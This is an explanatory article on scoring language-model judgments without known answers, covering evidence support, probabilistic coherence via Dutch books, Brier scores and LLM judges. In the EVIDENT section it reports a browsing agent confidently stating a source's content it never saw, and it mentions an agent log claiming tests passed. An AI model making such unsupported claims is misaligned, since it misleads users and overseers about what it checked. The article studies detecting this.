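# How to score language-model judgments when the truth is unknown: evidence, formal rules and internal coherence

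## What can be scored when the right answer is unknown

Most evaluations of language models count how often the model's answers match the correct ones. But many of the questions people now ask these models have no known answer. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed a model sixty days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the stock's return on a single trading day ten years later would fall within a certain range. The sixty-day periods end between August and December 2025, so nobody can score the answers before the second half of 2035.

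An evaluator can still examine that answer now. The sixty returns are evidence, though weak for a day in 2035. If nine of them fell in the range, a probability of 0.15 has some support and 0.60 has almost none. Probability theory requires the chances of landing inside and outside the range to add up to 1. The evaluator can also compare the answer with the model's other answers, since the model should give the same number when the question is reworded. These checks correspond to three criteria: evidence correspondence, formal conformity and internal coherence.

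None of the three measures accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. This forecaster never breaks a rule of probability but is almost certainly wrong. For the real ten-year forecasts, they could compute how large the contradictions were. Betting against consistent forecasts can't guarantee a profit, but someone betting against the model's numbers could make about 0.8 cents per dollar staked, on average, whatever the market did.

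### Four ways for the truth to be missing

The truth about the ten-year forecast is unknown only for now. All three criteria apply to it immediately, with "the evidence" meaning whatever exists on the day of the forecast, and in 2035 someone can check whether the scores were useful. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a set of 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. They point out two problems with instead testing a model on past questions with known outcomes. The model may have seen the outcomes in its training data, and some kinds of question have no useful past examples (they cite pandemic questions before 2020).

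In other cases the truth is never known, because observing it is too expensive or impossible. Psychologists who study human judgment have long faced this problem. *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) lists reasons, taken from a 1996 book by Cooksey, why a study may have no outcome to score against. For example, ethics or the law may prevent researchers from obtaining it, or the cases may be hypothetical. The paper describes a study in which 81 British judges made bail decisions on 41 written cases. The defendants did not exist, so no one could learn whether they would have appeared for trial. But seven of the cases were duplicates, so the researchers could check whether a judge decided the same case the same way twice. The judges also ranked the factors they thought they had used, and a researcher can compare such a ranking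 with the factors that actually predict the decisions.

An evaluator can run the same design on a language model. Duplicate cases and stated reasons test internal coherence, a bail statute would test conformity to formal rules, and the case file is the evidence. Unlike with a forecast, the evaluator cannot later check the scores against the outcome.

Sometimes the truth exists but the evaluator cannot recognise it. Paleka and colleagues ask how anyone will evaluate model forecasters once they are better than human ones. Building on earlier work by Fluri and others, they propose checking consistency, which takes much less skill than forecasting. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to Donald Trump winning a presidential election and 0.7 to somebody else winning it, a reader who knows nothing about politics can see that the probabilities add up to more than 1. Evaluators can therefore still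 score formal conformity and internal coherence largely as well as before when the model's ability exceeds their own. Evidence correspondence becomes harder to score. A person who cannot read a brain scan cannot tell whether it supports the diagnosis, and can at best check fragments, such as whether a passage the model quotes appears in the patient's notes.

Some questions have no single right answer. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, give as examples what a policy is worth and which of several options would suit a user. They took their method from stated-preference economics, where researchers ask people how they would vote on a hypothetical policy at a stated cost and have spent decades working out when to believe the answers. They gave six models a published survey on water quality and asked each to advise a household whether to vote for a clean-up that would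 cost the household a given amount in tax each year for five years.

Nobody knows the correct price of cleaner water. Some patterns of advice are wrong at any price, though. Support should fall as the tax rises, and with a household income of $75,000 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the older models in the study, recommended a yes in all 600 trials of the first round, including those at $3,000 a year. That breaks a rule which economic theory states in advance. The same model, when Alexander and Kling asked it to name the highest acceptable tax for a richer household, gave typical answers between $575 and $1,650, so it fails on internal coherence as well. (The two newest models passed every test of this theoretical kind that Alexander and Kling could score.)

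Evidence plays a smaller part in such questions. It bears on the facts behind the advice, such as what the policy would do and for how many rivers, and it can rule out some answers without identifying the best one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) address a milder version of the problem, in which raters must decide whether a comment is "toxic" and reasonable people disagree. They consider letting raters tick every option that seems reasonable, so that the standard becomes a set of acceptable answers. Alexander and Kling caution that a model could pass their tests by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, without weighing the policy at all.

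### Where the three criteria come from

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond (1917–2015) thought his colleagues disagreed about whether people judge well partly because they used different standards. Researchers in the tradition of Egon Brunswik compared judgments with facts. Dhami and Mumpower recount an early study by one of Hammond's students in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from the patients' responses to inkblots. The estimates correlated at 0.47 with the patients' IQ scores. The school of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky compared judgments with logic and probability theory. By that standard, ranking "A and B" as more probable than "A" alone is a mistake, whatever A and B are and whether or not they happen.

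Hammond called the fit between judgments and facts "correspondence" and the fit among a person's judgments "coherence." In 1996 he wrote that for people who study coherence, "no test of empirical accuracy may be available in principle or fact" (quoted in Dunwoody, 2009, *Introduction to the special issue*), and this is the feature of coherence that matters most when the truth is unknown.

Dunwoody traced correspondence and coherence back to philosophy, where they are rival theories of truth. A belief is true under the correspondence theory if it matches the facts, and under the coherence theory if it belongs to a system of beliefs that fit together. The old objection to the coherence theory, that beliefs can fit together and still be false, also applies to coherence as a test of judgment. Dunwoody thought Hammond's scheme was incomplete because it left out pragmatism, which ties truth to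 usefulness, and with it any criterion based on whether people reach their goals. Dunwoody also thought the scheme failed to distinguish coherence within one person from coherence between people.

Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence-correspondence distinction*, found that researchers used both terms inconsistently. Some used "coherence" as Hammond had, for the fit among a person's judgments. Others, such as Newell in 2005 and Stevens in 2008, meant the fit between a judgment and a formal model like Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. A judgment can have either property without the other. Some researchers had also widened "correspondence" to include speed, economy of effort and even reproductive fitness. Polonioli concluded that the field should stop using either word and ask instead whether people follow the relevant norms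 (rule-based rationality) and whether they achieve their goals (goal-based rationality). He granted that this contrast leaves things out and that "goal" needs a better definition.

His diagnosis seems right, but only half of the remedy helps here. Rule-based rationality is close to what an evaluator needs when the truth is unknown. Goal-based rationality is not, because the goal of a forecast is to be accurate, and accuracy is the very thing nobody can observe. So the three criteria keep Hammond's words and cut the territory differently. They separate the two senses of coherence that Polonioli found, and they put the available evidence where Hammond had the fact:

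- **Evidence correspondence** is the degree to which the evidence available to the evaluator supports a judgment.
- **Formal conformity** is the degree to which a judgment, or a set of them, obeys rules that someone stated in advance, such as the axioms of probability or the clauses of a policy.
- **Internal coherence** is the degree to which a model's repeated answers, reworded answers, reasons and verdicts agree with one another.

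One drawback of scoring answers against the evidence instead of the facts is that a high score doesn't guarantee that an answer matches the facts. A doctor who sees a clean scan and gives a low probability of a tumour has answered well, even if a tumour turns up a year later. The score also depends on what the evaluator knows, so an evaluator who has seen less evidence than the model may mark down an answer that is both true and well founded.

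*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a more basic objection to scoring coherence of any kind. It separates norms of coherence from norms about responding to evidence, and questions whether coherence norms apply to language models at all. People contradict one another, so the text a model learns from is full of contradictions, and a model that captured it faithfully should be incoherent. It is also unclear whether a model has degrees of belief for the norms to govern. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the question of belief by treating coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not express beliefs. Looking at the responses also helps with the worry about whether models should be coherent. A user who gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 for an event and its opposite can't rely on both, whether or not the model was obliged to be consistent. Contradictions are therefore worth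 measuring because they make the output worse as advice.

However, a lack of agreement counts against judgments more strongly than agreement counts in their favor. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared ratings with diagnoses and found that raters can be highly consistent without their consistency indicating which of them is more accurate.

### A border drawn by convention

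The line between formal conformity and internal coherence is a matter of convention. Paleka and colleagues list ten checks in a single table and call them all logical consistency. One requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1, and another requires two wordings of the same question to get the same probability. Both are equations that link a pair of answers. If an evaluator made "answer the same question the same way" a formal rule, most of internal coherence would become formal conformity. An evaluator could also treat every clash of probabilities as a disagreement among the model's own answers, which would make the axioms of probability part of internal coherence.

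A workable convention is to treat a contradiction as a failure of formal conformity if detecting it requires an outside rule, and as a failure of internal coherence otherwise. When a model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 to two wordings of one question, a reader can detect the contradiction knowing only that the question is the same. If the model gives 0.5 and 0.7 to an event and its opposite, the reader also needs the axiom that the two probabilities add up to 1. Probabilistic coherence, which means that stated probabilities fit at least one probability distribution, therefore belongs under formal conformity despite its name.

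The coherence of a model's probabilities can be tested exactly, even when the right answer is unknown. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which says that a set of probabilities fits some distribution if and only if no combination of bets at those odds (a Dutch book) guarantees a loss to whoever stated them. The test therefore uses everything the probability axioms imply about the answers given. No similar theorem settles whether a paragraph of reasons supports a verdict. Andrews also warns that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and terrible aims.

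The other reason is empirical. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each question about the next day's return five times, and 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five rounds. Its probabilities for related events still contradicted one another, and averaging the five rounds removed little of the contradiction because the answers varied so little. A single combined score for "consistency" would have hidden these contradictions.

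### Brier scores, proper scoring rules, calibration and LLM judges

The standard tools for scoring probabilities all need outcomes, so they cannot score the ten-year forecast itself. We can use them on questions with known answers to test whether models that do well on the three criteria also tend to be right.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not:

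$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 to explain why this kind of scoring is useful. Both forecasts become "yes" when reduced to yes-or-no predictions, but their scores differ. If the event happens, they score 0.2025 and 0.0025, and if it does not, they score 0.3025 and 0.9025. The more confident forecast therefore scores 0.2 better if the event happens and 0.6 worse if it does not.

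A Brier score means little without a baseline. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, and always answering with the overall frequency of "yes" can do better, even though it ignores the individual questions. In Li and colleagues' test on questions from the betting site Polymarket, this second strategy scored about 0.216 on events after the models' training. Four Claude models from the second half of 2025, given only the question, scored between 0.183 and 0.192.

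The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 gives a worse expected score of 0.25. In general, someone who believes $q$ and reports $p$ expects $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p = q$. The absolute difference between probability and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. Under it, the same forecaster expects 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but 0.30 for claiming certainty, so exaggerating improves the expected score. Some evaluators tell the model about the scoring rule. The instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) include the warning that "both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you."

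*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a model gives 0.8 to a hundred events and eighty of them happen, it is well calibrated at 0.8; if sixty happen, it is off by 0.2. Expected calibration error, which *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports for several models, summarises such gaps over groups of forecasts with similar probabilities. A forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.21, while one who always predicted the outcome correctly and with certainty would score 0. Li and colleagues use a standard decomposition of the Brier score, with separate terms for calibration, how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and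 how unpredictable the outcomes were.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades a model's output, usually in place of human raters. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses one both with and without a known answer. When the outcome is known, the judge decides whether "the FBI" counts as a match for "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Without needing a known answer, it also rates whether a forecaster's reasoning cites a given piece of evidence, and whether the reasoning accepts, weighs or rejects that evidence. Ratings of this second kind are part of scoring a judgment against evidence or against the model's own reasons.

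A judge's rating is itself a judgment by a language model, and it can vary when the model rates the same response again. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same judge rated each response ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. At least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent rating for that response.

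### One question, three answers

A town might ask a model how likely it is that its bridge will have to close for repairs within ten years. The file shows that 31 of 100 similar bridges closed within ten years of reaching the same age, and a written town rule requires every forecast to name the record it rests on. The town can score how well the model's probability fits the file, whether the whole answer follows the rule, and whether the probability fits the reason the model gives for it.

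- "0.31. Closure is more likely than not." The number fits the evidence. The answer names no record, so it breaks the rule, and the reason contradicts the number.
- "0.90. Of 100 similar bridges 31 closed, so closure is unlikely." This one names its record and satisfies the rule. The record does not support 0.90, and neither does the model's own reason.
- "0.99. Closure is all but certain." Number and reason agree. Nothing in the file supports them, and the answer names no record.

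## Scoring an answer against the available evidence

Suppose the town with the ageing bridge asks the model for a short written assessment, not just a number, and wants to know how much of it the town's own file supports. An evaluator can specify the body of evidence, split the assessment into separate claims, decide whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither, and then count the claims in each category.

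### Five claims about a bridge

Before reading the answer, the evaluator lists the facts in the file that bear on closure. There are six. Of 100 similar bridges, 31 closed within ten years. Inspectors in 2024 found rust on two of the eight main beams, and they also found that the river had washed soil away from one pier. A letter from an engineer recommends a weight limit. Two traffic counts give 4,000 vehicles a day in 2014 and 5,200 in 2024. The model's answer makes five claims:

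| Claim in the answer | What the file contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Of 100 similar bridges, 31 closed within ten years | The same figures | Supported |
| Inspectors found rust on two of the eight beams | The same finding, from 2024 | Supported |
| Traffic has grown by 30 percent since 2014 | Counts of 4,000 and 5,200 | Supported |
| The piers are in good condition | Soil washed away from one pier | Contradicted |
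| The town has set money aside for repairs | Nothing | Silent |

Two fractions come out of this:

$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60 \qquad \text{use} = \frac{\text{relevant facts used}}{\text{all relevant facts}} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67$$

The answer gets no credit for using the pier finding, because it states the opposite. If the model had left out its last two claims, support would have risen to 1.0 and use would have stayed at 0.67. The two facts it missed, the pier finding and the weight limit, are the ones that should worry the town most.

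Evaluators differ over the labels. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual) and counts only supported claims. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives each pair of claim and cited source 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, then averages the scores over the report. The bridge answer would get (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2 on that scale, and the false claim about the piers would lower the score no more than the unconfirmed one about money. Contradictions are better reported separately, because someone can still look for the missing budget record, while the file already contradicts the claim about the piers. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research on company documents, is stricter about citations. It counts a finding as unfactual, before anyone checks its content,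 if the finding cites nothing or cites a source that doesn't exist.

### A closed file or a judge that searches

Most LLM judges use only the context they are given. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where the judge $J$ receives an answer $x$ and context $C$ and returns a verdict $\hat{y}$. An evidence-seeking judge, or "Agent-as-a-Judge", works in a loop. It takes an action, such as retrieving a document, opening a file or running code, adds the result to what it has already found, and repeats until it gives a verdict. To meet the definition, a judge must obtain evidence, carry out a targeted check, or reassess a judgment after another check, so five models that read the same context and vote do not qualify.

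A judge can't reach some verdicts without the loop. If a coding agent writes in its log that all tests passed, a judge that only reads the log can't tell whether they did. A judge without outside sources also relies on what it learned in training, and You et al. warn that it may then penalise a valid approach it has never seen. It is less clear that searching improves verdicts in general. You et al. compared five judges that search on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, although those benchmarks mostly reward agreement with human preferences, which is a poor test of whether a judge finds the right evidence.

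Scores are harder to repeat when the judge searches the web. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) notes that web evidence changes over time and that this can alter results significantly, especially for time-sensitive claims. Two models scored a week apart may be judged against different evidence, so an evaluator who compares models should save the pages the judge finds and use them for every answer. For forecasts, the search also needs a cut-off date, because a page written after the forecast may contain the outcome.

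A closed file suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a model made good use of the material it had, as with the bridge. When an answer draws on a whole scientific literature, an evaluator using a closed file would label too many good claims silent.

### How finely to split

*CREDENCE* (2026) traces splitting answers into single facts back to FActScore, a method that Min and others introduced in 2023 for scoring long texts. Judging each fact separately shows where an answer fails, but the size of the pieces affects the score. Suppose the bridge answer had combined its first two claims in one sentence and its next two in another, and the evaluator passed a sentence only if the file supported all of it. Support would fall from 3/5 to 1/3, even though the information was the same. Anyone comparing two models therefore has to split both answers in the same way.

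When an answer is split into small pieces, the pieces lose their context. For example, only the surrounding sentences show that "Inspectors found rust on two of the eight beams" refers to a particular bridge in 2024. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small open models break each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, find evidence for each slot, and add up the results. On FEVER, a set of short claims to check against Wikipedia, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.7 to 61.1 percent. It recovered to 78.7 percent when the model then checked the passages it had found against the whole claim. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where splitting reduced accuracy, this second check recovered about half of the loss.

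Large pieces cause the opposite error. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found that multi-part statements often passed because the evidence supported some of their parts. Sentences may be a reasonable compromise. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found that models identified checkable claims about equally well by sentence and by single fact, though finding claims is easier than checking them. It used sentences because splitting text into facts required far more resources. *CREDENCE* cites 2025 work in which the best size depended on the checker, so trying two sizes on a small sample is worthwhile.

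Repeated claims should be removed before the supported ones are counted. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a model can otherwise raise its count by paraphrasing the same facts.

### Claims that rest on several documents

Checking the claim that traffic grew by 30 percent requires both traffic counts. A checker that looks for a single passage stating the growth would be too strict, because it would find none and label the claim "silent". A checker that only traces each number back to the file would be too generous. It would accept a growth figure calculated from the 2014 count on the bridge and the 2024 count on the ring road, even though the difference could come from comparing two different roads.

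Dey and Collomosse use the term "patchwork aggregation" for this error, in which each document supports one part of a claim but the documents together do not describe a single state of affairs. They use a separate model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, to test whether the passages a judge quotes entail the whole claim, and they report the share of "supports" verdicts that pass. Llama 3.1-8B gave the right verdict on 67.4 percent of claims in one dataset, but only 29.7 percent of its "supports" verdicts quoted a passage that entailed the claim. In one case from another dataset, the verdict was right but the quoted passage gave a different date. A judge can raise the share of verdicts that pass by rarely answering "supports", so this share should be reported alongside accuracy.

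Similarity of wording is a poor substitute for this test. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* sets a threshold on labelled examples, then scores new claims by how closely they and the question match a retrieved document. The claim "The piers are in good condition" would match an inspection report on the piers rather well, even if the report found them damaged.

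### Checking long research reports

AI search agents now write research reports with hundreds of claims, many of which lack citations because the agent combined several papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 944 sentences from 20 such reports, each labelled supported, inconclusive or contradictory. The checker reads the whole report for context and fails a sentence if any part of it fails.

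To get reliable labels, Huang and colleagues first asked specialists with PhD-level training to label sentences in reports on their own subjects. Among these sentences they hid 143 whose labels they already knew, including 120 with planted errors. The specialists labeled 60.8 percent of the hidden sentences correctly, so they must have missed at least 33 planted errors. Calling every hidden sentence unsupported would have scored 84 percent. The researchers then had AI agents dispute the labels and present evidence, and the specialists ruled on each dispute. After three rounds, each with a stronger agent, accuracy reached 90.9 percent.

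People seem much better at judging an argument about a claim than at finding the evidence themselves, which is encouraging for anyone who has to evaluate answers beyond their own ability. One acknowledged weakness of the procedure is that, over many rounds, the labels may drift towards the reasoning habits of the agents that challenge them.

The best automatic checker that compares single facts with snippets of search results scored 58.5 percent. Such checkers often rejected supported sentences because no snippet stated them. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepted almost everything, including 99 percent of the supported sentences, but a third of the sentences it accepted were unsupported. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own agent, searches for documents and then asks follow-up questions about the details in each one. It used the same underlying model as the others (GPT-4.1) and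 scored 83.4 percent at $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of five reduced the cost to $0.30 per claim and the accuracy to 77.9 percent.

### What the judge needs to see

A user asked an AI assistant what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) showed this reply to an LLM judge three times, and the judge found no error each time. When they added the passages, the judge noticed that one passage gave a price range per square foot, so it caught a mistake that it could not have detected from the reply alone.

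They repeated the comparison on 1,100 claims that people had already labelled, with three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. Their measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Without the source document the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587. With it they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The weakest judge with the document easily beat the strongest one without it. (Kumar and his co-authors had written down 81 testable predictions that they went on to run, and only 32 met the bar they had set. The predictions about this gap were among those that held.)

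Kumar and colleagues also tried looking for contradictions within each answer, which does not require a source. The judge found fewer errors this way, because the answers were consistent with themselves and contradicted only their sources. Checking an answer for internal coherence cannot replace checking it against the evidence here.

A judge given only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11 percent of the text, found 98 percent of the errors it found with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. Requiring a numbered citation for every complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. In a separate comparison, giving the judge another question's source raised false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 with no source to 20.9, while the right source lowered them to 7.5.

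Many evaluators give the judge a reference answer, but whether this helps depends on how many answers are acceptable. On news summaries, a judge with the article had a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a correct human-written summary lowered this to 0.618, apparently because the judge then objected to any detail that summary had left out. On questions with one right answer, the judge scored 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.852 with the source material.

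*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) looked at reference answers more closely. Finance professionals wrote 160 hard questions with answers. Experts then marked 1,200 model responses to these questions and to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, and five LLM judges tried to reproduce the experts' marks. The table gives results for GPT-4o, which had to pick the correct one of two responses. Agreement is measured by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

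| What GPT-4o had for comparison | Questions it could answer itself | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o was fair at judging answers to questions it could answer itself and poor at judging the rest, and it did worse when given its own wrong answers as references. With an expert's answer, it did well on both. The reference needs to be correct. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average agreement was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had verified, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a reference containing a deliberate mistake. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a judge should be trusted only if it can answer the question itself or is given a correct answer.

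When the truth is unknown, an evaluator can't give the judge a verified answer or check whether the judge could have produced one. These judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer more of the questions, but that doesn't help with a forecast for 2035. The evaluator can instead ask the judge a smaller question, such as whether a particular passage supports a particular claim. A person can usually verify the answer, even if the claim is part of a forecast that no one can check yet. The evaluator can test the judge on a sample of such questions before relying on it.

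### Right answers that the model never checked

The evidence so far has been whatever the evaluator holds, but it can also be whatever the model looked at. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with agents that operate a web browser. In one example, a user asks what the medical site WebMD says about burnout. The agent confidently describes WebMD's position, but its screenshots show only a page of search results on loosely related topics such as "Diabetes Burnout", and nothing on the screen resembles the answer.

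The benchmark has 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people wrote down what an agent must see in order to justify an answer, without prescribing a route or a particular choice. For a question about a protection plan this might be the price, the accident coverage and the warranty terms. When two annotators wrote such lists independently for 50 tasks, the lists matched on 48. An LLM judge then extracts the evidence from the screenshots and decides three things about each task $t$: whether the answer completes the task, $s(t)$; whether the agent saw the required evidence, $e(t)$; and whether that evidence supports the answer's main claims, $g(t)$. Each is 1 or 0, and the three scores are averages over the set of tasks $T$:

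$$\text{TSR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_t s(t), \qquad \text{ESR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_t s(t)\,e(t), \qquad \text{GSR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_t s(t)\,e(t)\,g(t)$$

TSR is the task success rate, ESR the evidence success rate and GSR the grounded success rate. Each measure adds a condition to the one before it, so the scores cannot rise from left to right.

Scores fall a long way when answers must be grounded in the evidence. Google's agent completed 87 percent of the English tasks, saw the required evidence in 70 percent, and gave a fully grounded answer in 56 percent. The agents' ranking also changes. Anthropic's agent completed more English tasks than OpenAI's (80 percent against 70) but gave fewer grounded answers (36 percent against 51).

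The judge agreed with human labels on 91 percent of 126 trajectories. In 27 cases it decided that Google's agent had succeeded but had not seen the evidence, and the three people who reviewed these cases confirmed this in 25. Nam and colleagues concede that their criterion is strict and may give too little credit to answers that combine what the agent saw with common sense. A strict criterion suits prices and opening hours, which a model cannot know from training. It suits settled facts less well, because an agent that knows the boiling point of water doesn't need to look it up.

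### When the support score misleads

The simplest failure occurs when the source is false. Kumar and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 questions together with a plausible wrong answer presented as background knowledge. Its accuracy was 33 percent, compared with 45 percent with no background and 95 percent with the correct background. A judge given the same false background would mark an answer as supported if it repeated the error. Real sources are rarely wrong throughout, but they can be outdated or disputed. Huang and colleagues also object that citation checks treat support from one text as support from the scientific literature. An evaluator can reduce the risk by checking the dates and standing of the sources separately, before the judge sees any claims.

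Selective citation is harder to catch because every claim in the answer may be supported. The shortened bridge answer, which left out the piers and the money, had perfect support. The use score reveals such omissions only if the evaluator listed the relevant facts before reading the answer and someone other than the model assembled the file. Even then, the score counts all facts equally, although a damaged pier matters more than a traffic count. A quotation can also be selective. Dey and Collomosse use a separate label for a passage that supports a claim until the reader sees the conditions or contrary findings around it. Their method does not solve this problem, so the judge has to read the text around the quotation.

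A judge may also fill gaps in the evidence with what it learned in training. In one of the experiments in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge without sources wrongly flagged 20 percent of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54 percent when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and to mark down anything different, although the wording of the two prompts also differed. Requiring the judge to quote a passage for every label helps. There is also a cheap test: replace the file with an irrelevant one and run the judge again. Every claim should now come back silent, and any that the judge still labels supported owes its label to the judge's memory. (An unstable judge may also change some labels between runs on the same file, so the evaluator needs a repeat run for comparison.)

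Sometimes the evidence is too thin to support or contradict any claim, so a careful model and a reckless one both score zero for support. The scoring can allow for this by treating "the file does not settle this" as a claim that the file can support. Thin evidence also limits how finely probabilities can be scored. If the register shows that 31 of 100 similar bridges closed, a 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.23 to 0.41, and doubts about how similar the bridges are add further uncertainty. This is enough evidence to reject a closure probability of 0.90, but not to mark 0.31 as supported and 0.35 as unsupported.

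### Why support and truth come apart

A supported claim can still be false, even when the sources are accurate and the judge makes no mistakes, because evidence usually makes a claim probable without making it certain. If the evidence makes each of a hundred claims 90 percent likely, an evaluator should label all of them supported and expect about ten to be false. Agreement among several judges won't help identify those ten if they all read the same evidence.

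A true claim can also lack support because the relevant evidence is somewhere else. WebMD may well describe burnout as the browsing agent claimed. The agent's answer would then be true, but its screenshots would still give a reader no reason to believe it. Similarly, the claim that the town has set money aside for repairs can be true without support in the file. If a clerk finds the council's budget vote in another cabinet and adds it to the file, the label changes from silent to supported, even though the town had already set the money aside.

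## Scoring probabilities against the rules of probability

An evaluator can catch some mistakes without reading the file. Suppose the town asks the model how likely the bridge is to close within ten years, and the model answers 0.6. In a separate session, the town asks how likely the bridge is to stay open for all ten years, and the model again answers 0.6. The two probabilities should add up to 1, so at least one answer is wrong, regardless of what the file contains or what happens to the bridge.

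To score a model's probabilities for coherence, the evaluator first chooses events whose logical relations are certain, such as a business closing within five years and the same business closing within ten. The model gives a probability for each event. The evaluator then measures how far these probabilities, taken together, are from the nearest set of probabilities that a single probability distribution could produce.

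### De Finetti's theorem

The axioms of probability have too many consequences to check one by one. De Finetti avoided this by treating probabilities as prices. At the model's prices, a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge closes costs 60 cents, and so does a ticket that pays $1 if it stays open. A bettor who sells one of each collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. The 20-cent profit is certain, so the two bets form a Dutch book.

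According to de Finetti's theorem, the probabilities that a model states for any finite collection of events fit some distribution exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. If a distribution fits, every bet priced at these probabilities has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no bet can win in every case. For the converse, the model's answers can be represented as a point with one coordinate per event, and each possible case as a point with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. The coherent sets of answers fill the convex shape whose corners are the points for the possible cases. If the model's point lies outside this shape, a plane separates the two, and the plane's coefficients are the stakes of a Dutch book.

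### Arbitrage profit

A bettor who can win 20 cents for certain can win $20 by betting a hundred times as much, so the profit only means something per unit staked. Let the events be $E_1,\dots,E_n$ and the stated probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. List the finest cases that the events distinguish, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $E_i$ happens in case $j$ and 0 otherwise. The bettor puts a stake $b_i$ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The arbitrage profit is the most that the bettor can guarantee when the stakes add up to at most 1 in size:

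$$\ell_\infty(p)=\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly unless the number of cases is very large. The solver maximises a number $t$, subject to the condition that the bettor's profit is at least $t$ in every case $j$. (To handle the absolute values, write each stake as the difference of two non-negative numbers.)

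The same number has a second meaning. It is the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any single answer:

$$\ell_\infty(p)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{i}\ \Big|\sum_{j} M_{ij}\,\pi_j-p_i\Big|$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all probability distributions on the cases. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) traces the result to work by Schervish and others in 2002 and by De Bona and Finger in 2015. The proof starts with the fact that, for any given stakes, the worst case gives the same profit as the worst distribution over cases, because an average can't fall below its smallest term. By the minimax theorem, the bettor can then choose the stakes after seeing the distribution. The best choice is to put the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability, and the expected profit equals that gap.

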